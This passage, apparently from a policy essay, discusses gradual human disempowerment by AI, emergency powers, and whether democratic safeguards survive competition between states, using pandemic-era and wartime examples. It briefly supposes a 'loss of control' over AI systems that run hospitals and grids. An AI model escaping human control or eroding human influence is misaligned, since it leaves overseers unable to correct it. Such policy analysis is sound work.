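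The main use of measuring human influence in an emergency would be to record how things worked beforehand, so that a legislature could later see which human roles had disappeared. Measurement does not itself stop anyone from losing influence. Governments would have to start collecting the data early, since a security service is unlikely to open its records in the middle of a war.

Kulveit and colleagues also recommend faster and more representative democratic procedures. There is some evidence that legislatures can adapt quickly. Edgell and colleagues note that during the pandemic, countries including Brazil, New Zealand and Romania introduced remote meetings or votes, Sweden reduced the number of members who had to attend, and Uganda's parliament met outdoors. These changes weaken the argument that a crisis leaves no time to consult a legislature, though they would help less with a decision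 that must be made in minutes.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly "stopgaps". Companies and governments have more reason to evade a limit the more money or power they lose by complying. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Whether safeguards can survive competition

The main objection to all these proposals is that safeguards which weaken a state will not last. A frightened government may drop them, or a rival without them may win. Vermeule (2011) called Ackerman's emergency proposals self-defeating in the title of an article, and it is clearly hard to persuade politicians to adopt rules that will restrain them when they most want to be free. The pandemic also showed that legal checks can hinder an emergency response. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, courts in some democracies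 made governments withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

Some safeguards would weaken a state only slightly. If they reduced its resources by 5 percent, its chance of defeating an equal rival would fall from 50 to 46 percent in the ratio version of Gennaioli and Voth's model, with the weight of money set at 3. If the same safeguards also made people trust the government enough to raise its resources by 10 percent, its chance would rise to 53 percent. Britain gained resources this way after 1688, because lenders trusted a government that Parliament could hold to its promises.

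The pandemic offers some support for the view that governments can respect democratic standards without doing worse in a crisis. Edgell and colleagues found no overall relationship between violations of those standards and reported Covid-19 deaths, and abusive enforcement was associated with more deaths. However, governments that restricted the press may have hidden some deaths. The finding also may not apply to war, because an enemy army, unlike a virus, studies its opponent's weaknesses.

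Trust is also less useful to a government that can pay for a war with AI income and fight it with machines. So the argument that trusted governments mobilize better is strongest while states still need taxpayers, lenders and soldiers. This is a reason to establish the safeguards before that need declines.

Selection between states is often too weak to eliminate those with a small disadvantage. If each state fought one decisive contest every ten years, and states without safeguards won 54 percent of the time, their share of all states would take about 570 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Conquest has also been rare since 1945. These facts are less reassuring if one war between two AI powers decides who dominates the world, but even then, a safeguard that used 5 percent of a state's resources would usually not decide the outcome.

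Governments can abandon safeguards far faster than competition can eliminate them. Turkey and El Salvador weakened their courts even though no foreign rival had defeated them. The more urgent task is therefore to make safeguards hard to drop, for instance by having emergency powers expire automatically. Legal rules alone are unlikely to be enough. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that formally declaring a suspension of treaty rights helped to limit abuse in countries where democracy was not already eroding, but not always in countries where it was.

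### When a crisis strengthens rights

A crisis can also leave people with more rights than before. Some conscripts, for example, gained the vote. In 2020, Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature, and they ordered lawmakers to write a law to prevent similar abuses. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that around a dozen European Union governments introduced measures under pressure in 2021 to strengthen the independence of judges.

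Reformers have the best chance when they already have a plan. In December 1942, the economist William Beveridge published a detailed proposal for social insurance in Britain, which assumed the country would also have a national health service. The wartime government delayed most of it, but the proposal was very popular, and the next government created the National Health Service in 1948. People could demand specific reforms when the state had asked almost everyone to contribute to the war.

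Not every opportunity produces reform. Ackerman hoped in 2004 that Congress might soon consider a new law on emergencies, but when Trump declared the border emergency in 2019, he could still veto an attempt by Congress to end it.

An AI-driven crisis might give people less bargaining power than Britons had in the 1940s, depending on the crisis. If a government won a war with autonomous weapons, it might see little reason to reward its people. But if a cyberattack or a loss of control disabled the AI systems that ran hospitals, power grids and tax offices, the state would urgently need people who could do the work by hand. They would be in a strong position to demand permanent human posts and limits on automation, especially if they had a draft law ready.
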